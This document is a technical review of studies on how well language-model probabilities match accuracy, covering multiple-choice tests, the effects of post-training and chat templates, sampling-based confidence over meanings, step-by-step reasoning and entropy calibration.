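In 2020, Jiang and colleagues found that T5, a model trained on web text to fill in missing passages, was poorly calibrated on multiple-choice tests. They listed the options with letters, but measured the probability T5 gave to each option's full text and rescaled these probabilities to sum to 1. The version with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) had an ECE of 0.231 on one group of tests and 0.248 on a harder one. GPT-2, a conventional next-token model, was no better, with an ECE of 0.244 on the first group. Both models also answered few questions correctly. T5 was right only 31% of the time on the first group and 27% on the second.

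Further training on question-answering datasets turned T5 into a model called UnifiedQA, which was far more accurate.

| Model (3 billion parameters) | Accuracy, first group | ECE, first group | Accuracy, harder group | ECE, harder group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 31% | 0.231 | 27% | 0.248 |
| UnifiedQA | 77% | 0.095 | 44% | 0.222 |

On the harder tests, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points but ECE barely changed. Most of the model's probabilities were close to 0 or 1, including many for wrong answers. The model gave "respiration" a probability of 1.00 and "photosynthesis" 0.00 when asked which process produces oxygen and sugar. Jiang and colleagues gave "a relatively emphatic no" to the question of whether such models are well calibrated.

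Jiang and colleagues found that the 11-billion-parameter version of UnifiedQA had a lower ECE than the smaller one on both groups of tests, at 0.067 and 0.175. In contrast, the larger network was worse calibrated among the image classifiers that Guo and colleagues compared. Jiang and colleagues suggest that language models differ because they are trained on so much text that the dataset no longer limits them.

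Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues tested four base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, each trained on 850 billion tokens. They used every multiple-choice task in BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tests, and MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. They also used three other tests, including TruthfulQA, whose wrong options are often popular misconceptions. When the answer options were labeled with letters, the largest models were well calibrated on all of these tests. Calibration improved with model size in almost every case.

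A model can be calibrated on a test without being good at it. For example, a model that can't tell which of four options is correct is calibrated if it gives each one a probability of 25%. Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration error across the BIG-Bench tasks, and their largest models were well calibrated even on logic puzzles that were difficult for them.

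Scale probably helped improve calibration between 2020 and 2022, but the question format changed too. BIG-Bench normally scores the text of each option, much as Jiang and colleagues did, and Kadavath and colleagues found better calibration when they switched to scoring the options' letters. So the two studies do not show how much of the improvement came from larger models and how much from the easier format.

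### What worked examples do

Calibration also improved when the prompt included a few example questions with their correct answers. Kadavath and colleagues usually found good calibration without examples, and better calibration with five.

He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, offer an explanation. A base model asked a question is uncertain about two things: which option is right, and whether the text will continue with a letter at all. The probability of a letter is therefore a product:

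P(letter) = P(letter, given that the reply starts with a letter) × P(the reply starts with a letter)

They call the uncertainty in the first factor "answer uncertainty" and the uncertainty in the second "format uncertainty". Suppose a base model assigns B 75% of the probability it gives to the answer letters, but there is only a 40% chance that the text continues with a letter. The raw probability of B is then 30%. If the model is right on 75% of such questions, the raw probability is far too low, although B's share among the letters matches the model's accuracy exactly.

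He et al. saw this pattern in Llama base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Without examples in the prompt, the models gave the four answer letters a low total probability on MMLU and were underconfident. Five examples raised the total, and ECE fell sharply. Labelling the options "(A)" instead of "A" helped for the same reason. Much of the uncertainty about format then fell on the opening bracket, so the probability of the letter after it was closer to the model's confidence in the answer.

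Many testers therefore rescale the probabilities of the four letters to sum to 1. This is reasonable, but the figure they report is then the probability of a letter given that the model picks one of the four, not the model's raw token probability.

Worked examples also require labelled data. Kadavath and colleagues drew theirs at random from the test being run, so the model had seen a few labelled questions of the same kind it was about to answer. There were only five, and they did not change the model's parameters, but anyone who wants the same calibration on a new kind of question would need at least a few labelled examples of that kind.

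### "None of the above"

A model can do well on lettered questions by comparing the options, without judging whether any of them is right. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in each question with "none of the above". The options for "Who was the first president of the United States?" might then be Barack Obama, George Washington and "none of the above".

Accuracy on MMLU fell sharply when "none of the above" replaced option D, and calibration on that option became much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose it far less often than it should have. The problem persisted with both five and twenty worked examples in the prompt.

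Another experiment suggests that the models could judge an option on its own. Kadavath and colleagues showed them a single proposed answer, which was the correct option half the time and a random wrong one the other half, and asked whether it was true or false. In this format, the largest model was well calibrated on BIG-Bench, though overconfident when its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. So the models had useful information about individual options, but the probability they gave to "none of the above" did not reflect it.

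A single new phrase was enough to spoil good calibration, even though the subject, the questions and the letters stayed the same.

### Before and after post-training

All the good results so far come from base models. The best-known comparison with a chat model is a pair of reliability diagrams in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). They plot GPT-4's confidence in each of the four answer letters on part of MMLU against how often that letter was right. The base model's chart follows the diagonal almost exactly, with an ECE of 0.007. After post-training the ECE is 0.074, and OpenAI writes that post-training "hurts calibration significantly".

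The error of 0.074 is calculated over all four letters. As the example above shows, the error for the top letter alone could be about twice as large. The charts also cover only one model on one subset of one test.

Kadavath and colleagues had already seen something similar. They trained their base models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which teaches a model to write replies that score highly with a second network trained on people's preferences. The resulting models looked very badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. If the other three letters share the remaining probability equally, this temperature lowers the top letter's probability from 99% to 76%, or from 90% to 55%.

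Because a single temperature corrected the model's calibration on all three tests, post-training seems to have sharpened its probabilities by roughly the same amount everywhere and left the information in them mostly intact. Kadavath and colleagues describe this as a quick experiment and warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature can correct.

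In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) looked for the same pattern in 14 chat models. They used five sets of multiple-choice questions and two phrasings of the instructions, for about 600,000 prompts in all. Each model wrote a short reply, and a program found the answer letter in the reply and recorded the probability the model had given it. Most of the models were clearly overconfident.

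Their probabilities were still useful for ranking answers. GPT-4 Turbo had an average AUROC of 0.855, and across the models AUROC had a correlation of 0.83 with accuracy. Plaut and colleagues let the models decline to answer when their confidence was below a threshold, which they chose using only 20 labelled questions. With one point for a right answer and a two-point penalty for a wrong one, this raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 1.7 to 27.0 points per hundred questions. Its probabilities did not have to be calibrated, because the threshold was chosen using labelled questions.

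Plaut and colleagues also conclude that calibration does not improve as chat models become more capable, but their evidence for this is weak. They found a correlation of −0.21 between accuracy and calibration error across only 14 models. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.67 to 0.36, so the data are compatible with a fairly strong tendency for more accurate models to be better calibrated. The study also included no base models, so it cannot show by itself that post-training caused the overconfidence.

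Studies that compare chat models with their own base models can come closer to showing this. He and colleagues found that every chat model had a higher ECE, averaged over seven tasks, than the base model it came from. Worked examples changed the format of the chat models' replies but did little to improve their calibration. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports overconfidence in other models built on Llama 3 and 3.1.

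*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) extended the GPT-4 comparison to open models from several developers and to four tests, including MMLU and GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions. In most model families, post-training pushed nearly all the probability onto one letter. Mistral's models were one exception.

Müller and colleagues also tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they give a letter. These split into two groups:

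- In OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral, the working settled on one option early, and the final letter had a probability close to 1.
- In the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoning models, the working compared several options. The final probabilities stayed spread out, and calibration was about as good as in the base models or better.

The models split by developer rather than by size, so Müller and colleagues suspect that the training recipe is the cause. They cannot test this because the details of the recipes are not public.

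*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) directly contradicts the common finding that post-training harms calibration. It compared Qwen3 base models with their post-trained versions and found that post-training lowered ECE and raised AUROC for three ways of measuring confidence and every model size tested. Other researchers, discussed next, found the opposite for Qwen3 when they read letter probabilities directly. Both results could be correct, because Qwen3 comes in several post-trained versions and confidence depends heavily on how it is measured. If so, post-training does not always harm calibration.

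### Post-training or the chat template?

A chat model normally receives its input in a chat template, a fixed layout with special markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. Base models receive plain text. Most comparisons of the two change both the training and the input format, so a chat model's poor calibration might come from the template instead of the training.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the two. They tested six open models on MMLU in three conditions: the base model, the post-trained model with plain text, and the post-trained model with its chat template. These are the ECEs:

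| Model | Base model | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

In all six models, ECE rose after post-training and rose again with the template. The average increases were 0.131 and 0.027. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore call post-training the main cause of the miscalibration and say the template makes it somewhat worse.

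That is right on average, but the model families differ. In Qwen3 4B, almost the whole increase came from post-training. In the two Llama models, about half of it came from the template. The large Gemma and Qwen increases dominate the average, so the template's share might have been much larger with other models. The instructions in the two prompts also differed slightly, so some of the template's effect could come from the wording.

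Post-training also made the models more accurate. With the template, Qwen3 4B's accuracy rose from 68% to 73%, but its Brier score worsened from 0.171 to 0.246 because its confidence estimates got worse by enough to outweigh that gain.

Comparing these figures with GPT-4's 0.074 does not show that GPT-4 was much better calibrated. The paper describes scoring all four letters, but its numbers fit scoring only the top letter. A model that was always certain and right 58% of the time would have a Brier score of 0.42 if only its top letter were scored, and 0.21 if all four were. Gemma 3 4B with the template was right 58% of the time, and its reported score is 0.416.

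A model can also have a low ECE when its confidences are uninformative, as with the constant forecaster. Müller and colleagues warn that this can occur in a chat model if its probabilities collapse to a narrow range that happens to match its accuracy. When a chat model scores almost perfectly on a test, it can be nearly certain of every answer and still be almost calibrated.

### Why post-training might cause overconfidence

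The most common explanation is that a reward for right answers is not a proper loss, so it pushes the model towards certainty in the more likely option. Kalai and colleagues cite the switch away from cross-entropy when they contrast the two GPT-4 charts, and Kadavath and colleagues say that reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward.

Preference training has a similar effect, and a short calculation shows how strong it can be. Standard preference training maximises a reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each reply by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the starting model gives two replies 60% and 40%, and people prefer the first in 80% of comparisons. The usual reward model represents that preference as a reward difference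 of ln 4.

| β | Odds of the first reply | Probability of the first reply |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 1 | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| 0.1 | about 1.6 million to 1 | over 99.9999% |

With β at 0.1, the model almost never gives the second reply, even though a fifth of people preferred it. Real training usually stops well short of this ideal, but it shifts the probabilities in the same direction. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite research that attributes miscalibration to this effect, called "preference collapse".

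A third explanation concerns the reward models used in RLHF. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models often give higher scores to replies that express high confidence, whether or not the replies are correct. Training on these scores then makes the chat model overconfident. This explains overconfidence expressed in words better than overconfidence in the probabilities of answer letters. A reward model scores the text of a reply, which doesn't show whether the chat model gave "B" a probability of 0.6 or 0.99, so some further step must carry the effect over to the letter probabilities.

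He and colleagues propose a fourth explanation, based on their two kinds of uncertainty. Post-training is meant to make the model sure about format, so that it answers the question instead of writing another question. But training adjusts a single set of token probabilities and does not separate format from content, so the model also becomes surer of its answers. They note that the preference data contained little of the knowledge needed for MMLU, yet confidence on MMLU rose.

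The evidence is mixed on which stage of post-training harms calibration. If improper rewards were the only cause, supervised fine-tuning should not harm calibration, because it uses cross-entropy. Consistent with this, He and colleagues found that in one family of models, built on Mistral 7B, confidence stayed level through supervised fine-tuning and jumped during preference tuning. Nakkiran and colleagues found a similar pattern on open-ended questions. But in another family, built on the first Llama, confidence had already risen during the supervised stage. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* also lists Tulu 3, a supervised-only version of Llama 3.1, as overconfident. And *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that RLHF added no significant ECE to a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, even after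 three passes through the data.

A proper loss favours calibration only on the training distribution, which helps explain these results. Supervised fine-tuning uses a small set of demonstrations, often written in a confident style, and its loss does not ensure that the model stays calibrated on exam questions unlike those demonstrations.

Training with an improper loss can improve calibration. Jiang and colleagues trained UnifiedQA further with two losses. One was cross-entropy over the listed options, which is a proper loss. The other was an improper margin loss, which only required the right option to score higher than each wrong one by a fixed amount. On the harder tests, cross-entropy lowered ECE from 0.222 to 0.161, and the margin loss lowered it to 0.144.

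Whatever causes the miscalibration, developers have had little incentive to correct it. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test depends only on which letter has the highest probability, so a model scores the same whether it gives that letter 30% or 99%. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that training pipelines will keep degrading calibration as long as developers judge them by accuracy alone.

### What letters cannot show about free answers

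People usually ask a chat model open questions and rarely ask it to choose between A, B, C and D. Good calibration on the answer letters is weak evidence that its replies to open questions are well calibrated.

Listing the options makes a question easier. A model that could never have produced the name of an obscure treaty may still recognise it in a list, or rule out the other three options. Its 80% is the probability that this option is the best of four, which differs from the probability that a name it produced without the list is right. Including "none of the above" made the test slightly more like an open question, because the right answer might be missing from the list, and calibration got worse.

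The list of options also narrows the range of confidence. When the probabilities of four options are rescaled to sum to 1, the top letter's probability is always at least 25%. The right confidence for an open question about somebody's birthday might be 1 in 365, and lettered tests don't include such cases.

Chat models pose a more practical problem, because they often open a reply with a word such as "Certainly" or "Sure" instead of a letter. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work showing that first-token probabilities match accuracy poorly. A tester can force the model to give a letter, but the resulting probability describes a reply that the model might not have written. A temperature that corrects letter probabilities also does not correct the probabilities of free answers. It usefully spreads probability over four letters, but applied to a whole paragraph it would also make every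 unlikely word more likely.

Müller and colleagues found a much higher ECE on multiple-choice versions of maths word problems and on GPQA, which need several steps of reasoning, than on MMLU, where most questions test recall. They left base models out of their tests of long written answers because those models could not follow the task well enough. They therefore could not compare each chat model with its base model on long answers, a comparison that is straightforward on multiple-choice questions.

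## Open-ended tests: the probability of a wording and the probability of an answer

An open question has no lettered options, so a model can give the same answer in many wordings, each with its own probability. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France gives one of the three replies below 90% of the time and names another city the other 10%.

| Reply | Probability | Tokens | Geometric mean per token |
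|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 |
| "It's Paris" | 0.25 | 3 | 0.63 |
| "The capital is Paris" | 0.20 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Any of the three | 0.90 | | |

If the model is right on 90% of questions like this one, its confidence should be 90%, but the probability of its most likely reply is 45%.

### Wordings compete for probability

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. The probabilities of all possible replies sum to 1, so one wording can gain probability only if others lose it. In one example, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A language model may give most of its probability to "Bathtub", which is not on the list, and very little to the rare phrase "Whirlpool bath". GPT-3 also ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous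 nation in North America, but "Canada" above "U.S. of A."

Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by dividing each option's probability after the question by its probability after a generic phrase such as "the answer is:". "Whirlpool bath" is rare after both, so the division cancels out its rarity. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy from 33% to 58% on one set of science questions but lowered it from 58% to 54% on a test of choosing how a passage continues. The corrected score can rank the options, but it is not a confidence, because it is a ratio that can be far above 1.

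Competition between wordings can also distort a model's confidence without changing its choice. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows when this competition cannot affect the choice. Suppose two options have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.15, and all other strings share the remaining 0.25. Even if all those strings were paraphrases of the second option, its total would be only 0.40, so the first option would still be more probable. But the first option's total could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.85, depending on how much of the 0.25 belongs to its paraphrases.

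A low temperature makes the problem worse, because temperature can change the order of the answers even though it never changes the order of the tokens. Suppose a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia in three wordings with a probability of 0.20 each, for a total of 0.60, and names Sydney in one wording with a probability of 0.40. If each wording starts with a different token and the rest is certain once that token is chosen, a temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them. Canberra's total falls to 0.43 and Sydney's rises to 0.57.

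### Longer replies

The probability of a reply is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks as the reply gets longer. Müller and colleagues used scientific and mathematical questions, and the average reply ranged from 286 tokens on the easiest dataset to 2,403 on GPQA. If every token had a probability of 0.99, the probability of a reply would be about 0.06 at 286 tokens and about 3 in 100 billion at 2,403. One of the methods they tested is designed to ignore differences of wording at each token, but it still multiplies the results together. Its scores were close to zero for both right and wrong answers.

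The geometric mean removes this penalty for length. (Perplexity, a common measure, is 1 divided by the geometric mean.) But the mean is not the probability of any event, so there is no frequency it should match. In the table above, the same answer gets three different scores, and the least likely reply gets the highest. The first few words of a long reply may be hard to predict and the rest very easy, which raises the mean without making the answer any more likely to be true.

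Length can also make a confidence measure look better than it is. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found that many uncertainty measures rise or fall with the number of tokens, and that this number alone predicts errors surprisingly well. A score can therefore separate right answers from wrong ones partly because the model writes more when a question is hard.

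### Grouping replies by meaning

Nakkiran and colleagues measured the answer probability by sampling. For each question, they:

1. put five other questions with their answers in the prompt, written in the style they wanted the model to use;
2. drew 50 replies at a temperature of 1;
3. reduced each reply to its core answer, using a program for most of the mathematics and a second language model for full sentences;
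4. on trivia questions, had the second model merge answers with the same meaning, such as "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA";
5. took the largest group as the model's answer and its share of the 50 replies as the confidence.

If 45 of 50 replies are Paris, three are Rome and two are Berlin, the model's answer is Paris and its confidence is 0.90. The answer counts as right if it matches the reference. Nakkiran and colleagues repeated this for up to 10,000 questions per dataset and calculated a smoothed version of ECE, which averages over neighbouring confidence levels instead of sorting them into bins.

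They sampled at a temperature of 1 because this reproduces the model's own distribution, which their theory describes. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues found that current measures of a model's confidence in the meaning of its answers are systematically miscalibrated, especially those that use a fixed temperature (*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, 2026).

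Fifty samples give only a rough estimate. If a model gives an answer 70% of the time, its share of 50 replies has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) show in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* that the estimate is also biased upward. Suppose a model gives each of two answers exactly half the time. In 50 replies, one answer will usually appear more often by chance, and the more common answer's share will average about 56%. This bias, called the winner's curse, arises because the same replies are used both to pick the most common answer and to estimate its probability.

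Wang and colleagues avoid the exaggeration by choosing the answer from one batch of 25 replies and measuring its share in another 25. This lowered ECE by 0.006 to 0.020 in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. The bias is small compared with the errors they found in chat models, which were all above 0.17. Their method needs a second batch of replies but no extra labelled questions, though checking whether the answers are right still requires labels.

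### When the groups should be calibrated

Pretraining never explicitly trains a model to estimate how often it will say Paris in any wording, so calibration at the level of answers needs an explanation. Nakkiran and colleagues start by extending the link between calibration and local loss optimality from single predictions to whole replies.

Suppose a model is right on only 80% of the questions where its confidence is 90%. One could correct it by multiplying the probability of every reply in the largest group by 4/9 and then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1. In the Paris example, the three wordings fall from 0.45, 0.25 and 0.20 to 0.40, 0.22 and 0.18, a total of 0.80, and the combined probability of the other cities rises from 0.10 to 0.20. The wordings keep their proportions, so the model's style doesn't change. Across these questions, the correction lowers the cross-entropy loss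 by 0.044 nats per answer.

The theorem covers all reweightings of this kind, in which the factor can differ between confidence levels but must be the same for every question at a given level. A model is perfectly calibrated over groups exactly when no such reweighting lowers its expected loss on the questions tested.

The theorem holds for any way of grouping replies, even a pointless one such as whether the number of letters is odd. So it cannot by itself explain why models should be calibrated over meanings. The explanation depends on which reweightings a model can easily learn.

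A language model can change the probability of a whole reply only by changing the probabilities of its tokens, starting with the first. To lower the probability of Paris, it has to adjust each possible first token according to how likely that token is to lead to Paris. A second theorem gives the form of this adjustment. If g is the chance that a reply starting with a given token ends up in the largest group, the token's probability is multiplied by 1 + (4/9 − 1)g and then rescaled. Suppose that one in 50 replies is "The capital is Lyon" and that the rest of the 10% is plain "Lyon":

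| First token | Probability | g | Multiplier | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.45 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| "It" | 0.25 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| "The" | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| "Lyon" | 0.08 | 0 | 1 | 0.16 |

The value for "The" is the difficult one because the model has to predict, before it names a city, that 91% of its replies beginning with "The" will name Paris. It must also estimate its overall confidence, 90%, to apply the right factor.

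According to Nakkiran and colleagues, a base model should be calibrated over meanings if it can predict its own distribution of answers before it starts to write. It only has to predict which answers it would give and how often, not which answer is right. Researchers can therefore check this condition without labelled answers, but they need labelled answers to test whether the model is calibrated.

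The argument has three links, and only one of them has a full proof:

| Link | Status |
|---|---|
| Calibration over groups is equivalent to having no reweighting that lowers the loss | Proved, including a version for approximate calibration |
| Pretraining has already made every reweighting that the model could easily learn | Assumed, with proofs only of weaker, related results |
| A model that can predict its own answers can easily learn the reweighting | Proved only that a small addition to the network could compute it |

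The last step may not hold, because training does not necessarily teach a network everything it could compute. The practical test also simplifies the theory by checking the model's predictions only before the first token, whereas the theorem uses them at every point in the reply.

The condition also assumes that the test questions resemble the pretraining text. Nakkiran and colleagues write that they would not be surprised to find miscalibration on TruthfulQA, whose questions involve popular misconceptions, but they did not run that test. Kadavath and colleagues obtained good results on TruthfulQA with lettered options, which don't show what would happen with free answers.

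### Short answers from base models and chat models

The experiments covered models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The mathematics problems came from GSM8K (grade-school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and the factual questions came from TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. Each model answered in a few words or in a full sentence, and it also answered the mathematics problems with step-by-step reasoning. This produced more than 650 evaluations.

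Nearly all the base models were well calibrated, whether they answered in a few words or a full sentence. The full-sentence results are stronger evidence because Nakkiran and colleagues varied the phrasing of their worked examples to make the models vary theirs. A model can spread its probability over many more wordings and still give each answer about the right total probability.

Size made little difference. Base models with under a billion parameters were also calibrated, and more accurate models were not noticeably better calibrated than less accurate ones. But on lettered questions, Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were better calibrated. This may be because small models have trouble connecting each letter to its option, which a free answer doesn't require.

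Every prompt contained five worked examples from the same dataset, which indicated what kind of question would follow and how to answer it. These results therefore do not show that a base model is calibrated on questions asked without such examples.

Many chat models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by preference tuning. The preference-tuned version was much worse calibrated than the other two. This fits the theory, which covers only training with a proper loss. But they compared versions from only one model family, and the evidence from multiple-choice tests on which training stage worsens calibration is mixed.

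Wang and colleagues found severe overconfidence in five commercial chat models from early 2026. They used SimpleQA, Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions from many fields) and PopQA (questions about mostly obscure people and things). These are the ECEs, measured with separate batches of replies:

| Model | SimpleQA | Humanity's Last Exam | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
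| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Mistral Large | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.47 |

On SimpleQA, the largest group held 84% of Claude Opus 4.6's replies on average, but the model was right only 48% of the time. It gave many of its wrong answers repeatedly. Grouping replies by meaning solves the problem of competing wordings, but it measures only how consistently a model gives an answer. A model that has learned a falsehood can repeat it in all 50 replies and get a confidence of 100%.

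Question difficulty probably doesn't explain all of this overconfidence, because the base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were calibrated on SimpleQA despite its difficulty. But Wang and colleagues tested no base models, so we can't tell from their results whether post-training caused the overconfidence.

### Step-by-step reasoning

Base models became underconfident when they wrote out their reasoning on the mathematics problems. They were calibrated on the same datasets when they answered immediately, so mathematics itself did not cause the underconfidence. Chat models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2.

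Underconfidence arises because the most common answer can be right far more often than a single attempt. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem in 60% of attempts and each of ten wrong answers in 4%. In 50 attempts, the right answer will appear about 30 times and each wrong one about twice, so the most common answer is almost certain to be right. On a test of such problems, the model's confidence would be 60% and its accuracy close to 100%. Nakkiran and colleagues call this a weak plurality and found it on GSM8K.

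The 60% is still an accurate forecast of whether the next attempt will succeed, but it is too low as a measure of confidence in the most common answer. With trivia questions, by contrast, if a model alternates between two composers and names one of them 60% of the time, drawing more samples won't show who wrote the symphony, and the more frequent name may well be wrong on 40% of such questions.

Raising the right answer's probability from 60% to nearly 100% would greatly reduce the loss, by about half a nat per problem. On this theory, pretraining doesn't achieve this because a model at the start of its working can't predict which answer the working will reach. Step-by-step reasoning is useful because the model can't produce the same answer immediately, so the condition for calibration fails where reasoning helps most.

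Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by adding an adapter, a set of extra weights much smaller than the network itself, to each of five Qwen2.5 base models. They trained the adapter on GSM8K to give the model's final answers immediately, with the same frequencies as in 50 full replies. For step-by-step replies, the adapter had to match the distribution of final answers without going through the reasoning. The original model was well calibrated where the adapter came close to matching this distribution, and poorly calibrated where it failed.

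This comparison had only 15 points, all from one model family and one dataset. Most of the points with poor results were step-by-step replies, which differ from short answers in many ways besides predictability. The most informative case is the smallest model answering in full sentences. It wrote no reasoning, but its adapter performed poorly and the model was poorly calibrated, as the theory would predict.

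A related experiment suggests that models have little usable information about their answers before they reason. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, compared four versions of a Qwen2.5 chat model on mathematics problems. They tested whether how concentrated a model's probabilities were just before the first token separated the problems it would solve from those it would not. The AUROC was 0.594 for the original chat model and 0.644 for the best version. After reinforcement learning it was 0.320, which is worse than chance, because the model tended to be more certain about its first token on problems it went on to fail. Its token probabilities became informative only once it had committed to a line of reasoning. But the experiment measured ranking rather than calibration, and certainty about the first token is a crude substitute for a prediction of the final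 answer.

Müller and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that reasoning does not always harm calibration. They tested chat models and reasoning models on seven scientific and mathematical datasets, drew ten long replies to each prompt, and measured how often the final answers agreed. Agreement was well calibrated across model families, while the other three methods they tested failed. Under the theory, both post-training and long reasoning were reasons to doubt that these models would be calibrated.

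This doesn't refute the theory, which gives conditions under which calibration should appear and doesn't rule it out elsewhere. The two studies also measured different things:

- On multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues had the model judge each option separately as correct or incorrect. With only two possible verdicts, the larger group always holds at least half the replies, which leaves less room for a weak plurality.
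- Their main summary is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins. This can be perfect for a badly calibrated model. If accuracy were 58%, 70%, 82% and 94% at confidences of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the correlation would be 1, although the model would be underconfident by 28 points at the bottom.

Their reliability diagrams also show good agreement, so the second point doesn't account for the conflict. Whether reasoning harms calibration seems to depend on the model and the form of the question. Müller and colleagues list three cases in which agreement fails: when a model repeats the same mistake, when a question has several valid readings, and when the grouping merges different answers or splits identical ones. They expect the grouping to be harder on fully open questions, which they did not test.

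A base model's good calibration on short answers does not simply transfer to a reasoning model either. Some methods feed the reasoning model's reply to the base model and use the base model's token probabilities as the confidence. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tried this with five Qwen3 models and found that it did worse than measuring agreement between the reasoning model's own answers. A likely reason is that long chains of reasoning are unlike the base model's training text.

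### Long text without a single answer

A story or an encyclopedia article has no final answer to put into groups. For such text, *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) uses a different definition of calibration. A model is entropy calibrated if its log loss, which is its average cross-entropy loss per token of human text, equals its entropy, which is the same average over text that the model generates itself. For example, if its loss on human text is 2.5 nats per token, its loss on its own text should also average 2.5 nats per token.

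If the entropy is too high, the model is underconfident and its text becomes incoherent, and if the entropy is too low, the text becomes repetitive. This definition doesn't involve truth, so a model could satisfy it while writing falsehoods.

Cao and colleagues measured both averages in base models with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. The loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, but the entropy of the models' own text kept rising. In pretraining, a model always predicts the next token of real text. When it writes, it continues from its own output, and each small error makes the text a little less like its training data.

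A low training loss does little to prevent this drift. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) derives an upper limit on the gap between the two averages, summed over a text of T tokens. The limit grows roughly as T to the power 1.5, so it is about eight times as high for a text four times as long. This is a worst case, but it shows that even a model very close to the true distribution can drift far over a long text.

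Larger models drifted almost as much as small ones on ordinary prose. Cao and colleagues fitted a power law to how the gap between entropy and loss changes with scale. For articles and stories, the exponent was about 0 in the older model families and −0.13 in the newer ones. For code, it was about −0.2 in the older families and −0.35 in the newer ones. Cutting the gap to a tenth would take a ten-billion-fold increase in scale at an exponent of −0.10, and about a thousandfold increase at −0.33.

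They explain the difference with a simplified model of rare tokens. A program learns from a list of m tokens and then generates text from it. Whenever it produces a token that it saw only once, the rest of the text goes wrong. The chance of producing such a token is the share of the list made up of tokens that appear only once, the same quantity that Kalai and colleagues use to estimate errors about birthdays. If the frequency of the r-th most common token is proportional to 1/r^α, this chance shrinks as m^(1/α − 1). In prose, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0 and more data barely reduces the chance, because new rare words keep appearing. In code, α is about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33. The predictions are close to the measured values, but with only three datasets, the match could be partly luck.

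Chat models can nevertheless write long, coherent replies. Cao and colleagues found that post-training and a temperature below 1 both lower the entropy, but they also raise the loss on human text because the model gives less probability to much of what people write. In the largest chat models, the entropy fell too far, and the models went from underconfident to overconfident.

In theory, this trade-off is avoidable. Cao and colleagues prove that a procedure can calibrate the entropy without raising the loss, if one can train a predictor of how uncertain the rest of a text will be after each possible next token. The procedure uses these predictions to adjust each token's probability, much like the reweighting in the Paris example. It would need a separate predictor for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the text, so it is unusable in practice.

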